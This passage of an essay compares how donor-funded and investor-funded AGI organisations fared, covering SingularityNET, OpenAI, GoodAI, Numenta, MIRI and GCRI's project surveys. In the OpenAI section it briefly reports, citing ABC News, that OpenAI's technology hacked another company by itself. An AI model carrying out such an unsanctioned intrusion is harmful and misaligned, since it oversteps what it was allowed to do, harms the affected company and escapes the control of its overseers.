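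The next release, in 2026, was the alpha of Omega Hive, which SingularityNET describes as teams of AI minds that users can direct, inspect and correct. It grew out of work on OmegaClaw, the project's software for running AI agents. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel credited his team with "a string of breakthroughs" on OmegaClaw in a single week. In the same post he said he has opened the annual AGI conference for the last several years by saying there has never been a more exciting time to work on AGI.

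Goertzel was more sober after the 2026 conference. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he warned that each component needs a lot of adjustment between the first promising results and practical use, and that adjusting dozens of them at once inside one agent becomes intractable. This is because the number of pairs that may interfere with each other grows quickly, from 66 in a system with 12 components to 276 in one with 24. He proposed starting with a working hive, measuring it on a set of tests, and improving it in small steps under human guidance.

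This plan is sensible, but it only starts measuring 18 years into a project whose central idea was always to combine many components. Goertzel's claim of "breakthroughs" would be more convincing if someone outside the project scored the system on tasks that his team couldn't prepare for. A test like ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, would also allow a direct comparison with the big companies' models.

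SingularityNET has a better record on its more modest promise, to build a marketplace. It put a first public version online in 2019. It set no date for achieving AGI, so it has not missed a deadline on that goal.

Goertzel may have influenced the field more by helping to make "artificial general intelligence" the usual name for the goal than through his software. He promoted the term through a 2007 book of that title and the conference he has led since 2006, at a time when most researchers avoided the subject.

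### OpenAI on gifts and on investors' money

OpenAI's charity spent about $91 million from 2016 to 2018, when donations funded its laboratory, and produced several results that other researchers adopted. In 2016 it released Gym, a free collection of standard tasks for programs that learn by trial and error. In 2017 it published PPO, which became one of the most widely used methods for training such programs.

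Another 2017 result, a joint project with DeepMind, turned out to matter more. It taught a program what people want when they can't write the goal down:

1. The program tries something, and a person watches two short clips and picks the better one.
2. A second program learns to predict such choices and turns its predictions into a score.
3. The first program trains to get a high score, and the person compares more clips.

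OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

OpenAI also began developing its language models with donated money. The first GPT, released in June 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion and could write passable paragraphs. A month later, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. It released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

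Donations therefore paid for much of the early method, and investors paid to use it on a scale that donations could not have reached. But Google, a profit-seeking company, also paid for part of the research that OpenAI's donor-funded work relied on, because all the GPT models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The later results also look better partly because they built on the earlier ones.

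OpenAI also started to become less open before it took on investors. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it didn't release that version until November. This makes it harder to blame the loss of openness on profit alone, though OpenAI was already planning its for-profit company by then. It later sold access to GPT-3 but kept the model private.

In late 2026 OpenAI's models are among the most capable in the world. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup. When it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a report that another OpenAI model searched the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) on its own,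 found 948 flaws that could let an ordinary user take over a machine, and wrote fixes for a human to review. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion that November.

Whether this is AGI depends on the definition. Greg Brockman said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society objects that neither he nor Jensen Huang of Nvidia named a definition or a test. The objection is correct, although the society isn't neutral, since Goertzel leads its conference and has a rival design. Altman had gone further that July, claiming that the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, had arrived. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that this was days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company by itself.

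OpenAI's record is mixed across the four senses. It has survived, has had more influence than all the others combined, and is the only one with a serious claim to have delivered. It has only partly kept its purpose, because its founders promised donors in 2015 a laboratory free from financial obligations as well as a good outcome for humanity.

### GoodAI and Numenta

GoodAI and Numenta are useful comparisons because both pursued general intelligence for years without depending on gifts or on a big technology company.

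GoodAI relied on its founder's investment. In 2015 it released Brain Simulator, a free program for designing and testing AI systems. It later worked on Badger, a design in which many copies of one simple learning program would cooperate to solve tasks none of them had seen. It has since focused more on nearer-term work, including long-term memory for language models and a video game whose characters use such models. None of this is general AI, and few laboratories have adopted GoodAI's designs.

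Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, produces intelligence, and to build software on the same principles. Its first system, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), learned sequences and detected unexpected events. Companies could use it to find faults in their servers, but it was far from general intelligence.

Numenta's researchers then developed the theory behind the Thousand Brains Project. They propose that the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, which each learn their own models of objects and vote on what they are sensing. The project's software copies this with small learning modules. Each module moves a sensor over an object, maps the object's features, and compares its estimate of what the object is with those of the other modules. The software can recognise objects after little training, but two decades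 of work have not yet produced anything close to a general intelligence. Numenta also had influence beyond its own software through Dileep George, a co-founder who left to start Vicarious, another brain-inspired AI company.

| Organisation | Surviving | Promised system | Influence | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Yes | No | Large, partly unwanted | Reversed |
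| OpenCog | Yes, mainly through SingularityNET | No | Modest for the software | Kept |
| SingularityNET | Yes | Marketplace yes, AGI no | Modest | Kept |
| OpenAI | Yes, with investors | Disputed | Very large | Kept in part |
| GoodAI | Active into the 2020s | No | Small | Mostly kept |
| Numenta | Yes, partly through the Thousand Brains Project | No | Some | Kept |

The two most influential organisations also strayed furthest from what their first donors paid for. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that both changed course when they met an obstacle. OpenCog, by contrast, kept its purpose and basic approach and remained marginal in the field.

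### What the surveys of AGI projects found

Looking only at well-known organisations gives a distorted picture, because people forget the ones that vanished. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small US research group, tried to list every active AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) lists 45, most of them at universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists 72.

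The 2020 list of AGI projects draws on searches of the web, company and software databases, academic journals and conference papers, as well as suggestions from readers. It sorts projects by features such as size and type of institution. A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even a blog post or a website update, whether or not that activity involved progress on AGI. Projects that closed during those three years still counted, which may be why the list includes Uber AI Labs, although Uber announced in May 2020 that it was shutting the lab down.

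Of the 45 projects on the first list, 33 (73%) were still active in 2020. The 12 that had stopped were eight projects led by university researchers, three companies, and one project belonging to Singapore's defence laboratory. The known reasons for stopping were ordinary. Some leaders retired or moved on, and Microsoft bought one of the companies, Maluuba, a sale its owners may well have considered a success.

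Fitzgerald and colleagues later found 25 more projects that had been active in 2017, which brought that year's total to 70. Of these, 57 (81%) were still active in 2020. That figure is misleading because it includes the 25 added projects, 24 of which (96%) were still active in 2020, almost certainly because projects that have ended are much harder to find three years later. The 73% survival rate for the original 45 projects is the better estimate, since the first survey listed them before anyone knew which would last.

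| Type of institution in 2020 | Projects at least partly of this type |
|---|---:|
| Private company | 39 |
| University or other academic body | 15 |
| No formal institution | 7 |
| Nonprofit | 6 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 |
| Government | 3 |

The column adds up to 76 because four projects are counted under two types. Two of these, OpenAI and SingularityNET, were each part nonprofit and part private company. Without them, there were only four nonprofit projects. Nonprofits made up about 8% of the field and private companies 54%. Neither survey lists MIRI. The surveys covered groups trying to build AGI and left out those working only on safety, so by 2017 the people best informed about such projects no longer counted MIRI as a builder.

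These tables can't show how well donor-funded projects do, because the survey recorded the type of institution and not where its money came from. A nonprofit can get its money from contracts, and a project with no institution may depend on volunteers or on one person's savings. GCRI also warns that it used only published information and that its totals are minimums. It searched mainly in English and left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the large neural networks behind today's leading models, unless they said they were aiming at AGI.

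Most of the data collection ended in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Alphabet has since bought Vicarious, which was on the list, and many companies now say they are building AGI. A new count by the same rules would probably find far more projects and an even smaller share of nonprofits.

### Does donor money fail, or was there too little of it?

A pessimist can point out that nobody has built an AGI with donations in a quarter of a century, and that the one organisation that came close used investors' money. Defenders of donor funding reply that donors never gave enough for a proper test.

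Six failures by nonprofits would be weak evidence against donor funding, because nearly all the other AGI projects failed too. If any AGI project has a 5% chance of reaching the front of the field, whoever pays for it, the chance that none of six nonprofits gets there is 0.95 to the power of six, or about 74%. Even if each had a 20% chance, all six would fail about 26% of the time. These organisations also aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. Goertzel worked for the Singularity Institute, started OpenCog with its help and then co-founded SingularityNET.

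The projects differed too much to compare directly. GCRI estimated that the largest project in 2020 had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

A lack of money doesn't explain every failure, and it is a poor explanation for MIRI's. Theoretical research mostly needs money for salaries, and MIRI could pay them. In December 2020, when it announced that its main research had largely failed, it also told supporters that it wasn't holding its usual winter fundraiser because its plans were unsettled and it had already received more than $6 million that year.

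MIRI's research may have lacked variety. A reader who commented on its 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If so, donors paid for a reasonable test of a few related ideas, not of alignment research in general. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with its turn to public campaigning and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research.

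OpenCog was more plausibly short of money, since Goertzel had to look hard for even $45,000. A small budget can explain why it didn't build an AGI. It is a less convincing reason for having no striking result on a smaller problem after 18 years, because a good design should show some advantage before it is finished. EleutherAI's volunteers also had little cash. They never matched the size of GPT-3, the model they set out to replicate, but they released smaller models that worked, helped by a method that others had already tested.

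Lack of money matters most in OpenAI's case, where the two sides are partly talking about different things. Donations failed to raise the billions that its founders came to think they needed, but that doesn't show that a donated dollar achieves less than an invested one. OpenAI's first $91 million seems to have been very well spent, which could somewhat encourage a donor with a cheaper idea to test.

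No one can know what would have happened without the donations, either. Google had published the transformer and had far more computers than OpenAI, so it might have built something like GPT-3 a year or two later, or seen no reason to hurry. Without the Singularity Institute, people might have started worrying about AI safety later, and DeepMind might have found it harder to raise its first funding.

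Testing whether donations work less well than investment would require comparing two teams with similar designs and budgets, one funded by donors and the other by investors. The closest comparison is OpenAI before and after 2019, but its budget changed at the same time as its funders.
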